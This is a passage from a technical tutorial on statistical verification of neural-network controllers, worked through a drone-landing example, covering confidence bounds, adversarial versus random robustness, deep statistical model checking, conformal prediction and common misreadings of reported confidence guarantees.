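This requires a very accurate value for a. If the grader flags 10 of 1,000 responses known to be harmless, the 95% interval for a is 0.005 to 0.018. With a measured rate of 0.011, q could be anything from zero to about 0.006. Estimating a to within 0.001 would take about 38,000 harmless responses.

Having people check the responses that the grader flags is more efficient. Suppose the grader flags 110 of 10,000 responses and people confirm 10 as harmful. The one-sided 97.5% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful responses that the grader catches then falls from 0.0133 to 0.0018.

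Misses are more dangerous than false alarms because they make the model look safer than it is, and checking flagged responses does not reveal them. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the miss rate of language models that screen for attacks. It counts how many labelled attacks the screening model misses, using only attacks that were not used to write the model's instructions, and computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit on that rate.

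The same approach works for a grader. If it misses two of 200 known harmful responses, its miss rate m is at most 0.036 with 97.5% confidence. Dividing 0.0018 by 1 − 0.036 gives an upper limit on q of about 0.0019, with at least 95% confidence overall. This assumes that the people are always right and that the 200 responses were drawn at random from the kind of harmful responses this model produces. A grader tested on crude insults may miss far more than 3.6% of subtly dangerous medical advice.

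### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Cardelli and colleagues object that measuring robustness under random inputs may be inappropriate for safety-critical systems, because adversarial inputs often occupy a negligible part of the input space.

Random noise may almost never change a linear classifier's output, even when a much smaller deliberate change would. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each one moves the image a distance of about 388σ. If the classifier's boundary is 5σ away, this noise crosses it only about three times in 10 million, because almost all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can cross it with a change of just over 5σ, about 1/78 of the length of the noise.

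Baluta and colleagues offer some evidence that robustness to random noise is correlated with robustness to attacks. For each image, they found the largest perturbation size at which random noise caused errors less than about one time in 1,000, and compared it with the smallest perturbation an attack needed to cause an error. Across 25 images per network, the average correlation was about 0.85 for each of two standard attacks, although it was only 0.39 for one network.

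A high correlation means that images which resist noise tend to resist attacks too. It does not show how small a successful attack can be. Baluta and colleagues also suggest using their measure to compare networks, but they computed their correlations across images within one network. They also sketch two classifiers where the one whose nearest error is further away has more errors nearby.

Mangal and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that many systems have no attacker. Rain and sensor noise are not chosen to make the classifier fail, so their effect on the drone depends on how often they cause errors. An error that requires one exact combination of 150,528 pixel values may never occur in use. This argument is sound if the test noise resembles what the drone encounters in use. Independent noise in each pixel does not resemble the effect of a raindrop on the lens.

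The reply is much weaker for a public chatbot, because its users choose their prompts and can share the ones that work. A failure rate of one in a million over ordinary prompts does not limit the failure rate on a prompt that someone has spent a week refining. Users can also send the same prompt repeatedly. If it produces a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts on average, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

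The drone may need both kinds of test. A failure rate measured under realistic rain and glare is the right evidence for ordinary flights, but it gives no upper bound on the damage from a printed pattern designed to look like a landing pad.

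## Testing neural controllers in closed loop

A controller's decisions affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier's label for one image has no effect on the next image. If the drone's network sets the thrust slightly too low, the drone falls faster, and its next sensor readings show a lower altitude and a higher speed.

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write this loop as two equations:

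Y(t) = g(X(t), W(t))

X(t + 1) = f(X(t), u(Y(t)), V(t))

X is the true state of the drone. The sensors g turn X into readings Y, with noise W. The network u turns the readings into a thrust setting, and the physics f combines that setting with the current state and the wind V to give the next state. Control engineers call the physical system the plant.

Checking the network alone tests only its output, u. If the thrust is 1% too low to hold the drone's weight and nothing corrects it, the drone gains 0.98 metres a second of downward speed in ten seconds, just under the limit of 1 metre a second. If the network adds thrust as the measured speed rises, the error doesn't build up. If the speed reading arrives late, the correction may come too late or overshoot. The same error in u can therefore be harmless in one loop and cause a failure in another. A network tested alone can also fail on readings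 that never occur in flight.

Recorded data have a similar weakness. A network that agrees with an older controller on 99% of recorded readings may still crash the drone, because one wrong action can take it into a state the older controller never reached.

Cleaveland and colleagues bound how far apart two flights can drift when only their noise differs. The difference Δ grows by a rule of the form

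Δ(t + 1) = kΔ(t) + e

where e comes from the noise and k combines the largest factors by which the plant, the sensors and the network can each magnify a change. With e = 1 millimetre and k = 0.99, the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres. With k = 1.01, it reaches 39 metres after 600 steps. The network's own factor is only one part of k. The bound is also pessimistic, since it adds up magnitudes and ignores corrections that cancel errors. Running the whole loop includes those corrections.

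### From simulator to verdict

The sampling loop is the usual one, except that the network chooses the actions. Before the first run, the engineers freeze the network's weights and switch off any random exploration left over from training. They also clear any memory the network has at the start of each run. At each time step, the program computes the sensor readings, passes them to the network, applies its action and draws the next state. The monitor's verdicts on the runs give an interval for p, which the engineers compare with θ.

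A landing counts as one run no matter how many decisions the network makes during it, so the statistics of the earlier sections apply unchanged. Some networks output probabilities for several actions instead of a single action. The controller can then draw an action at random from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. These two methods can give different values of p, so the engineers have to test the one they will use in flight.

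### Deep statistical model checking

Deep statistical model checking applies this procedure to tasks written as an MDP, with the network as the scheduler. Whenever the simulation reaches a choice, the tool passes the current state to the network and takes the action it returns. If the state does not allow that action, the run moves to a "stalled" state. Substituting the network's next-best action instead would hide the mistake.

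They built the method into modes and tested it on Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that AI researchers use as a benchmark. A car on a grid has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step it can change its horizontal and vertical velocity each by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine actions. The road is slippery, so each action has a 20% chance of having no effect. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 15 inputs, including the car's position, its velocity and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions.

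In training, the network gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 20 to 50 for crashing. Heavier penalties taught it to stand still or drive in circles, and lighter ones taught it to crash quickly. The developers chose these numbers because training worked well with them, so a high score does not necessarily mean a high probability of success. They separately checked whether the car eventually crashes and whether it reaches the goal without crashing first. The second check is the better test because a parked car avoids crashing but never reaches the goal.

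The developers estimated each probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, for starts at zero speed from every cell of the track. Plotting the results on the track gives a heat map of where the network is weak. The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest of three tracks, but above 0.5 over large areas of the other two.

In a stress test, the researchers raised the probability that an action fails from 20% to 50% without retraining the network. A low success rate could then mean either a bad network or an impossible task. To tell these apart, they used an exhaustive checker to compute the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each cell. Even perfect driving could not always reach the goal, but the network matched the highest achievable probability only near the goal line, so much of the shortfall elsewhere was due to the network.

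The heat maps also showed a problem that the training curve did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average score rose slightly and the probability of success over the whole track also rose, but in an area near the start that probability dropped below 0.25. An engineer who kept the network with the highest score would have chosen the one with this dangerous area. On a ring-shaped track, a network that had always trained from the starting line had learned only the bottom route, not the top one.

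A single p can hide the same kind of weakness in the drone. If the drone lands safely with probability 0.997 from 95% of starting states and 0.90 from the rest, its overall p is 0.992, which satisfies the buyer. A buyer who wants at least 0.99 in each of 20 ranges of wind speed needs 20 separate tests of 299 clean landings, or 5,980 in total.

The confidence level in a heat map applies to one cell at a time. The larger of the two standard tracks has 30 × 33 = 990 cells, including walls, so up to about 50 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. These errors do not matter for an area where p is 0.25, but they do matter for a claim about the worst cell.

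### How the cost grows

The developers enlarged one track by dividing each cell into smaller squares. At the finest scale, the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell barely rose, but each run had more steps, so the computing time per cell grew in proportion to the scale of the track.

Testing every cell still took a lot of computation, because the number of cells grows with the square of the scale. The whole scaling study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on one machine.

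The amount of testing needed depended more on the quality of the network than on the size of the track. Barely trained networks crashed almost every time and well-trained ones almost never did, so both were quick to test. Half-trained networks took the most runs, because outcomes vary most when p is near 0.5. For the same half-width and confidence, a normal approximation needs about 1,800 runs at p = 0.95, compared with 9,600 at p = 0.5. Each network evaluation took 1 to 4 milliseconds, which the developers considered negligible.

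### Training curves and separate test runs

MoGym combines training and checking in one toolbox. It takes a model in the JANI format and presents it through the interface that most reinforcement-learning software uses. After training, it passes the network to the tool modes for deep statistical model checking.

Its developers saved a network every 1,000 episodes and measured each one's probability of reaching the goal. On Racetrack, this probability kept moving between about 20% and near the optimum, even after the average training score had levelled off. The best network reached the goal with an estimated probability of 97.30%, compared with 99.99% for perfect driving. On a model of a car in a city, the best network scored 86.57%, slightly above the true maximum of 86.45%, which is possible because the score is an estimate with a half-width of one percentage point. Picking the highest of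 many estimates also biases the result upwards, as with scheduler sampling, so the chosen network should be evaluated again on new runs. Training failed on two other models, an elevator system and a communications protocol.

MoGym needs a formal model of the task, which most reinforcement-learning benchmarks lack. PyDSMC, a Python tool from 2025, needs only a simulator with the standard Gymnasium interface, which has one function to start a run and another to advance it by a step. The drone's engineers could wrap their existing simulator in these two functions.

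Many papers on reinforcement learning report performance by plotting the average score during training. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues use the tool to test this practice. They repeatedly paused training and measured the current network in separate runs without exploration. The training curve lay mostly outside the confidence interval from these runs and peaked at a different time from the scores in these runs. A network chosen at the peak of the training curve was substantially worse than the best one available.

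Gros and colleagues give three reasons: the network takes random exploratory actions during training, the average covers few runs, and the network changes while those runs accumulate. Their effects vary in direction and size, so there is no simple correction. They found cases where the curve was accurate or led to a good choice, but describe them as rare. Measuring at every training step takes a lot of computation, so they recommend measuring at regular intervals.

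Measuring several properties can also explain a poor score. In a grid world with moving obstacles, one network had a low average score of 0.14, with later rewards discounted. It reached the goal 49% of the time and almost never hit an obstacle, but its runs were long. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stood still until time ran out.

PyDSMC's defaults do not suit the drone. They allow a relative error of 5%, which is too coarse for a threshold of 0.99, and they use unsound methods based on the normal distribution. For a simulated car that reached its goal in every run, the tool reported an interval from 1 to 1. For a running robot that scored below zero in 0.9% of 2,000 runs, its upper limit was 0.0131, but the Clopper-Pearson limit is about 0.0142. The engineers can instead request a sound method and an absolute error. The tool then calculates the worst-case Clopper-Pearson sample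 size before it starts.

A sound method also needs correct inputs. Gros and colleagues state that the total score in a driving benchmark lies between −100 and 150, but they report an average of 208.79 from EBStop, a sound method. The reward rules allow scores up to 250. If the tool was given the stated limits, its interval for that average has no guarantee.

### Three control problems

In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) tested neural controllers on three physical systems. The first was a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The second was a two-legged robot that has to walk a given distance in five seconds without falling, tilting more than 45 degrees or drifting sideways. The robot's network has two layers of 400 neurons, which Zarei and colleagues say exhaustive tools cannot handle. The third was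 a magnet held in the air above an electromagnet. The magnet's accumulated position error has to stay below a limit for five seconds. The randomness came from the starting states of the car and the robot, and from the target height of the magnet.

For each property, they tested whether p was above or below several thresholds. The table combines their verdicts at an error limit of 0.01.

| System | Property | p | Average runs per test |
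|---|---|---|---|
| Car | At the top within 4 seconds | Below 0.3 | 3.5 to 34 |
| Car | At the top within 7 seconds | 0.3 to 0.6 | 5.4 to 120 |
| Car | At the top within 10 seconds | 0.6 to 0.9 | 6.6 to 160 |
| Robot | Walks further than 2.4 units | 0.88 to 0.98 | 13 to 74 |
| Robot | Walks further than 3.0 units | 0.80 to 0.88 | 11 to 160 |
| Magnet | Error below 1.00 | Below 0.5 | 3.6 to 16 |
| Magnet | Error below 1.05 | Below 0.5 | 4.6 to 36 |
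| Magnet | Error below 1.10 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 8.9 to 330 |

(The paper's text and tables disagree about which way some verdicts point. This table follows the only reading that makes the results consistent with each other.)

The tests were short because most of the thresholds were far from p.

The stopping rule has the flaw described in the section on stopping early, because it uses the whole error limit α at every check. After each batch of runs, the program computes how probable such a one-sided result would be if p equaled the threshold, and it stops if this probability is below α. The error probability can exceed α when p is close to the threshold, although Zarei and colleagues state that it is at most α whenever p differs from the threshold, without any indifference region. If p and the threshold are both 0.5, the law of the iterated logarithm guarantees that the rule will eventually stop,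 and by symmetry it stops on each side half the time. For a p just below 0.5, it must therefore be wrong almost half the time.

They repeated each test 100 times. When α was 0.05, at least 95% of the repetitions agreed with the majority verdict, except for the magnet's 1.10 limit with a threshold of 0.5, where 92% did. This doesn't measure agreement with a known answer, and 100 repetitions are too few to detect a small excess of errors. Most of the verdicts far from the threshold are probably correct. For a drone whose probability is close to 0.99, the engineers should use a fixed plan, Wald's test or a confidence sequence instead.

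### Replacing one controller with another

Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a conventional controller that needs too much computing time. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) tests whether such a network behaves like the original controller. Its example is a lane-keeping system for a car. The original, a model-predictive controller, solves an optimisation problem at every step, and the networks learned from samples of its decisions.

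The property is that the car's distance from the middle of the lane drops below a limit within τ seconds. Each controller has a curve that gives the probability of this for every τ. The two controllers conform if the curves never differ by more than a tolerance c. The test simulates both, finds the largest gap λ between the observed curves and compares it with c. With n runs of each controller, the approximate confidence in the answer is

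1 − 2e^(−n(λ − c)²)

The network with 30 neurons per layer failed at every tolerance, with an observed gap of 0.98 or more. The one with 45 neurons passed at a tolerance of 0.40 but failed at 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and its observed gap was about 0.36 in most tests. Networks with 60 and 300 neurons did no better in a separate comparison of 200 runs each, with gaps of 0.31 and 0.35.

Wang and colleagues' results support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that a sufficiently large network can replace the original controller. A tolerance of 0.40 would allow a drone's probability of landing in time to fall from 0.99 to 0.59.

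Showing that the two curves differ by less than a useful tolerance, such as 0.005, at 95% confidence would take about 148,000 landings with each controller, even if the observed curves were identical. The test also recalculates its confidence after every batch without dividing the allowed error probability among the batches. If the buyer cares only about the 60-second deadline, testing the new network directly against 0.99 takes far fewer landings.

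### Building long scenarios from short ones

Testing a controller in every combination of roads, junctions and weather repeats a lot of work. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates short scenarios once and combines the results. It adds this method to VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, and tests a neural driving controller on straight roads, intersections, roundabouts and curves.

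A car enters an intersection differently after a straight road than in a simulation that begins at the intersection. The method corrects for this by importance sampling. If a starting state is twice as common after the straight road as in the separate intersection runs, runs from that state count double.

The same idea works for a drone that approaches and then descends. Suppose half of the separate descent runs start slowly and land safely with probability 0.995, while the other half start fast and land safely with probability 0.975. The plain average is 0.985. If 90% of real approaches end slowly, the slow runs get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the fast ones a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The corrected value is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.975 = 0.993, which changes the verdict.

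With these values, weighting reduces the precision of 1,000 descent runs to that of about 610 unweighted ones. Reweighting also cannot account for approaches that end in states from which no descent run started.

In practice the starting states vary continuously, so the program estimates how common each one is with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed state and adds the curves together. The program also passes the monitor's state from one segment to the next. For example, a monitor that forbids a second near-stop needs a record of whether the first has happened. The controller must depend only on the current state, so the method does not cover networks with memory.

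Pomalapally and colleagues compared the combined estimates with direct simulation for seven long scenarios and four properties. They ran each scenario, long or short, 1,000 times. Of the 28 estimates, 20 were within 0.05 of the direct result, and the average gap was 0.039. The table gives five of the comparisons.

| Scenario | Property | Direct | Combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, intersection | At most one near-stop | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.006 |
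| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | Never slow for more than three steps in a row | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.000 |
| Straight, intersection, straight | Steers hard for three steps in a row | 0.628 | 0.548 | 0.080 |
| Straight, then one other segment at random | Drives fast, then slowly, then fast | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Straight, then the three others in random order | Steers hard for three steps in a row | 0.310 | 0.426 | 0.116 |

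Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the largest gap, 0.116, to poor overlap between the states in which one segment ends and those in which the next begins. Chance in the direct runs cannot explain the gap, since the 95% interval for their estimate of 0.310 is about 0.28 to 0.34. But that estimate may itself be unreliable. In a separate experiment with a time limit, 76 direct runs of the same scenario gave 0.513 for the same property. If the true value were 0.310, a result that high would occur less than once in 1,000 attempts, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of runs.

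In 15 minutes, the combined method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average as direct simulation. Its estimates differed from their reference values by 0.029, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation. But each method used its own 1,000-run result as the reference, so the comparison would not reveal a systematic error in the combined method. When the 15 minutes also had to cover the short scenarios, the two methods were practically equal. The combined method mainly saves time by reusing one set of short runs for many long scenarios.

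The combined estimate has no ε and δ guarantee. The usual bounds cover a simple count of independent runs, but this estimate also has errors from the density estimates, the weights and the chaining of segments. Kernel density estimation is accurate in the limit of unlimited data, but that does not bound its error for 1,000 runs. An average gap of 0.039 is acceptable for finding weak scenarios early in development. But it is nearly four times the failure probability that the drone's buyer allows, so the final claim still needs direct runs of the complete flight.

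### Conformal prediction and risk measures

Two other approaches use each landing's STL robustness value, its margin of success or failure, instead of a 1 or a 0.

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, predict this margin for a new run. They first train a surrogate model, a simple function that estimates the robustness from parameters such as the starting height and the wind. They then use conformal prediction, which measures the size of the surrogate's error on each of m runs not used in training. The standard version sorts these errors in increasing order and takes the one at rank (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the half-width d, where ε is the permitted probability of a miss. The robustness of a new run lies within d of the prediction with probability at least 1 − ε.

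The interval is valid whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the surrogate, provided the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A poor surrogate only makes the interval wider. If the whole interval is above zero, Fan and colleagues classify that parameter region as safe. If it contains zero, they split the region and try again.

The guarantee holds for any number of runs m, since less data only widens the interval. But for ε = 0.01, if m is less than 99, the required rank is higher than m and the standard interval is infinitely wide.

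For the drone, the simplest version needs no surrogate. After 99 landings, the next one will have a higher robustness than the worst of the 99 with probability at least 0.99. This conformal probability averages over the 99 landings as well as the next one, so 99 successes do not establish that p is at least 0.99. A drone with a p of 0.98 would also land safely 99 times in a row 13.5% of the time. For a continuous robustness value, about 37% of such sets of 99 have a worst value that fewer than 99% of future landings exceed. Reducing this 37% to 5% takes 299 landings, the same number that the Clopper-Pearson limit requires.

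Cleaveland and colleagues use risk measures instead. They negate the robustness, so that higher values are worse. The value-at-risk at level 0.99 is the 0.99-quantile of the negated robustness, and the conditional value-at-risk is its average over the worst 1% of landings. They compute an upper limit for either measure from N independent runs.

For the value-at-risk at level β, the program takes the observed quantile at β plus

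√( ln(π²N²/(3δ)) / (2N) )

With β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this sum is above 1 until N reaches about 139,000, so smaller samples give no limit. The bound is loose partly because it splits the error budget by 1/i², which would let engineers check after every run. With a fixed N, the highest cost in 299 landings is a valid limit.

The limit on the conditional value-at-risk also requires a known maximum cost. For the worst 1% of landings at 95% confidence, it gives nothing better than that maximum until N is about 15,000. (Cleaveland and colleagues define this measure with β as the share of ordinary outcomes, but in their formula for the limit, β is the share of bad ones.)

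| Method | Guarantee for the drone | Fewest landings | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model checking | p is at least 0.99, with 95% confidence | 299, all successful | None |
| Conformal prediction | The next landing is better than the worst so far, with probability 0.99 | 99 | None |
| Value-at-risk | 99% of landings have at least a stated robustness, with 95% confidence | 299, or 139,000 with Cleaveland and colleagues' bound | None |
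| Conditional value-at-risk | The worst 1% have at least a stated average robustness, with 95% confidence | About 15,000 | A known lowest robustness |

All four need independent runs from one fixed distribution. Cleaveland and colleagues also show how to extend a risk estimate from simulation to the real system when the difference between simulated and real trajectories is bounded.

The engineers can get two of these guarantees from the same data. If 299 landings all succeed and the lowest robustness among them is 0.03, they can report with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99, and with the same confidence that at least 99% of landings have a robustness of at least 0.03. The second statement implies the first, and from it the buyer also learns how close the drone comes to the limits.

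## Checking what a reported guarantee means

A supplier might tell the buyer that the drone's controller is "verified safe with probability 0.99 at 95% confidence". This claim is consistent with several different test results, some of which do not meet the buyer's requirement.

### Three numbers, one of them missing

The 0.99 refers to p, the probability that the drone lands safely. If p is 0.99, one landing in 100 fails on average, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 landings is 63%. "Safe" means only that a run satisfies the formula, so the reader needs to see the formula.

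The 95% confidence level describes how often the method is right, so raising it does not make the drone safer. Supporting the claim that p, the probability of a landing without a failure, is at least 0.99 takes 299 landings without a failure at 95% confidence and 688 at 99.9%.

The supplier's sentence leaves out the third number, the width of the interval. The reader also can't tell whether 0.99 is an estimate, a lower limit or the threshold of a test.

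| What 0.99 might be | A result that fits | What it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate | 99 successes in 100 landings | p is between 0.945 and 0.9997 |
| An estimate | 9,900 successes in 10,000 landings | p is between 0.988 and 0.992 |
| A lower limit | 299 successes in 299 landings | p is at least 0.99 |
| The middle of an indifference region from 0.985 to 0.995 | Wald's test accepts the drone | p is above 0.985 |

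Only the lower limit shows that the drone meets the requirement. The first estimate does not even rule out five failures in 100 landings.

### What the 95% refers to

Before the first landing, the interval the engineers will compute has at least a 95% chance of containing p. After the last landing, the interval and p are both fixed, so the interval either contains p or does not. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for treating the method's 95% as the probability that a particular interval contains p.

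Their main example is a lost submarine, 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two air bubbles rise from random points along its length. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the hatch lies between them half the time. The stretch between the bubbles is therefore a valid 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position. If the bubbles surface nine metres apart, they came from opposite ends, and the hatch must be between them. If they surface half a metre apart, the hatch is between them only about 5% of the time. The rescuers can see the distance, so it would be absurd to report 50% confidence in either case.

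Statisticians call a group of outcomes like "bubbles half a metre apart" a relevant subset, because the method's success rate within it differs from the overall rate. Relevant subsets also occur with standard methods such as Student's t interval for an average, where wide intervals contain the true value more often than narrow ones.

The drone's landings have no counterpart to the distance between the bubbles, because if the runs are independent, the number of successes contains all the information about p in the verdicts. But the reader may know something that is not in the data. Suppose a company trains 1,000 controllers, ten with p = 0.999 and 990 with p = 0.985. It tests each on 299 landings and computes a one-sided 95% lower limit for its p.

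| True p | Controllers | No failures in 299 landings | Lower limit of 0.99 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10 | About 7 | True |
| 0.985 | 990 | About 11 | False |

The method works as promised, since only about 11 of the 1,000 limits are wrong. But about 18 controllers receive the statement "p is at least 0.99 at 95% confidence", and it is false for about 59% of them. A buyer who sees only those 18 reports would be badly mistaken to give each a 95% probability of being true. To calculate the probability that a particular controller meets the requirement, the buyer also needs a Bayesian prior, which describes how common good controllers are.

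### Can anyone be "95% confident" in one interval?

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, held that the user of an interval decides to act as if it contained the true value, and that the theory guarantees only that such actions will be right at the stated rate in the long run. This guarantee suits a buyer with a fixed rule for accepting drones. Under a sound rule, a drone that misses the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever the buyer believes about it.

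Mayo's *In Defense of the Neyman-Pearson Theory of Confidence Intervals* (1981) also defends the theory without turning the confidence level into a probability for one interval. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had objected that the "best" interval is sometimes trivially true, as with the distant bubbles. Mayo replies that such critics mistake the confidence level for a measure of the final result's precision.

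Other defenders, such as Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich, want to keep the everyday phrase "95% confident". They argue that it is shorthand for saying that a statement comes from a population of statements that are 95% accurate, and that we have no other basis for judging it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, answer that we often do. An interval belongs to many groups, such as all intervals from the same method or only the wide ones, and each group has its own success rate. The definition of a confidence interval does not determine which rate to use.

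Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, try to identify when the 95% applies to the observed interval. They treat confidence as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the interval contains the true value. If there is a relevant subset, someone who notices it can buy the bet at one price and resell it at a higher one for a guaranteed profit. They prove that no relevant subset exists if the confidence uses all the information in the data and some technical conditions hold. The submarine interval doesn't use all the information because it ignores what the distance between the bubbles implies.

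This result gives limited support for the everyday reading of the drone's interval. The proof requires continuous measurements. For counts, confidence matches coverage exactly only in the limit of large samples, and a test with no failures is far from that limit. The bettors in the argument know only the data and the statistical model, so the result does not apply to a buyer who knows that most of the company's controllers are bad.

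The supplier may not know what the 95% means either. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* is a systematic review that covers about 12 studies of how people interpret confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. All six were false under the standard theory, but only about 2% rejected them all, and experience made almost no difference.

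García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, object that an interval has two legitimate interpretations, so accepting some of these statements does not prove a misunderstanding. But one of the six statements was that if the experiment were repeated many times, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of the repetitions. This is wrong on any interpretation, because the true mean is the same in every repetition. Morey and colleagues report that 63% of the participants who were not students accepted it.

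A supplier can avoid the dispute by writing "we used a method whose lower limits are correct at least 95% of the time, and it gave a lower limit of 0.99".

### What acceptance means near the threshold

If the supplier used Wald's test, "verified" means that the test accepted the drone. The test's error limits do not apply inside the indifference region, which for the drone runs from p₁ = 0.985 to p₀ = 0.995. A drone can therefore miss the requirement of 0.99 and still fall inside this region.

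The test rejects a drone when the likelihood ratio f rises to A = 19 and accepts it when f falls to B = 1/19. Wald's operating characteristic gives the probability L that the test accepts a drone with a given p.

1. For the given p, find the power h, other than zero, for which one landing leaves f^h unchanged on average. This requires p(p₁/p₀)^h + (1 − p)((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^h = 1.
2. Since f starts at 1, f^h also starts at 1, and its average is still 1 when the test stops.
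3. The test stops with f close to B if it accepts and close to A if it rejects, so L·B^h + (1 − L)·A^h = 1.
4. Solving for L gives L = (A^h − 1)/(A^h − B^h). With these limits, that simplifies to 19^h/(1 + 19^h).

For p = 0.988, the first step gives h = −0.527, so 19^h is 0.212 and L is 0.212/1.212, or about 17%. For p = 0.99, h is −0.172 and L is about 38%. The formula ignores overshoot, which raises the true values to roughly 18% and 40%.

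The buyer had asked for an error limit of 5%, but a drone that fails 20% more often than the requirement allows has about a one in six chance of passing. Raising the lower end of the region to 0.99, as in the section on Wald's test, makes the 5% limit apply to every drone that falls short of the requirement. The table compares the two regions, using Wald's formula and error limits of 5%.

| True p | Accepted, region 0.985 to 0.995 | Accepted, region 0.99 to 0.995 |
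|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.988 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 38% | 5% |
| 0.992 | 66% | 29% |
| 0.995 | 95% | 95% |

The second region requires a longer test and leads to more rejections of drones that only just qualify. A drone with a p of 0.992 now passes 29% of the time instead of 66%. A supplier who is confident that the drone's p is well above 0.99 loses little by agreeing to the second region.

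The tool's settings may obscure the choice. PRISM centers the region on the probability in the query, and the user enters its half-width. A query for 0.99 with a half-width of 0.005 produces the first region. To get the second, the engineers have to ask about 0.9925 with a half-width of 0.0025, even though the requirement is still 0.99.

A reader who knows only the indifference region can still take an acceptance as evidence that p is above the region's lower end, whatever threshold the report mentions. The supplier can also publish the whole acceptance curve. *Binomial SPRT*, a worked example for clinical-trial software, does this for a test of an event rate. It gives the probability of each decision and the average sample size at true rates from 2% to 16%.

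### Twenty claims at once

A longer report might give a separate 95% interval for each of 20 ranges of wind speed. If the intervals come from independent runs and each has exactly 95% coverage, the probability that all 20 contain their true values is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. On average, one of the 20 doesn't contain its true value, and readers can't tell which from the report.

If the intervals share runs, they are not independent, and the probability could be even lower. Dividing the allowed error probability among the claims, as for repeated checks, works whether or not the intervals share runs. Each of the 20 claims then gets an error probability of 0.0025 instead of 0.05. For a lower limit of 0.99, this roughly doubles the number of clean landings needed in each range, from 299 to 597, which seems a modest increase for 20 claims.

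A buyer who accepts the drone only if it passes in every range does not need this correction, as with several requirements tested together. It is needed when the report publishes every interval and readers rely on all of them, or when the supplier quotes only the ranges where the drone did well.

### The best of fifty checkpoints

During training, the engineers save 50 versions of the network, called checkpoints. Suppose each fails on 4% of landings, and the engineers test each one 100 times and keep the one with the fewest failures.

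- A single checkpoint gets through 100 landings without a failure with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%.
- The probability that at least one of the 50 does so is 1 − (1 − 0.017)⁵⁰, or about 57%.
- After 100 landings without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 2.95%, which is false because the true rate is 4%.

This limit would be wrong only 1.7% of the time for a checkpoint that the engineers chose beforehand, but it is wrong 57% of the time for the best of the 50. The data and the formula are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only "100 landings, no failures" can't detect the problem.

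Giving each checkpoint a fiftieth of the error budget raises the upper limit to 6.7%, which is valid but not very useful. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new landings is usually better, as with the schedulers in an earlier section. This checkpoint would probably fail about four of the next 100 landings.

Repeating a test until it passes has the same effect. A drone with a p of 0.985 passes Wald's test about 5% of the time. If the engineers change the random seed and start again after every rejection, the drone has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A report that mentions only the last attempt would look normal. Readers should therefore ask how many networks, properties and attempts there were, including unreported ones.

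### Runs that are not independent

Landings that share random conditions are clustered, so they tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose the simulator generates one wind pattern for each simulated day, and the engineers run 50 landings on each of 20 days. If the drone always fails under one wind pattern in 40 and never fails under the others, the true probability p of a safe landing is 0.975.

The probability that none of the 20 days has the bad pattern is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. If none does, all 1,000 landings succeed, and the usual formula gives a lower limit of 0.997 on the success probability at 95% confidence. If the 1,000 landings were independent, a drone this bad would almost never succeed in all of them. Running 50,000 landings on each day would only push the false limit closer to 1.

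The evidence consists of 20 days, all of them successful. It supports only the much weaker claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 86% of days are safe.

When some runs fail, differences between the days can reveal dependence. If 50 failures all happen on one day, the landings were clearly not independent. When no runs fail, the record can't reveal dependence this way, so the reader has to ask what the simulator draws afresh for each run and what it reuses.

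### When the simulator differs from real use

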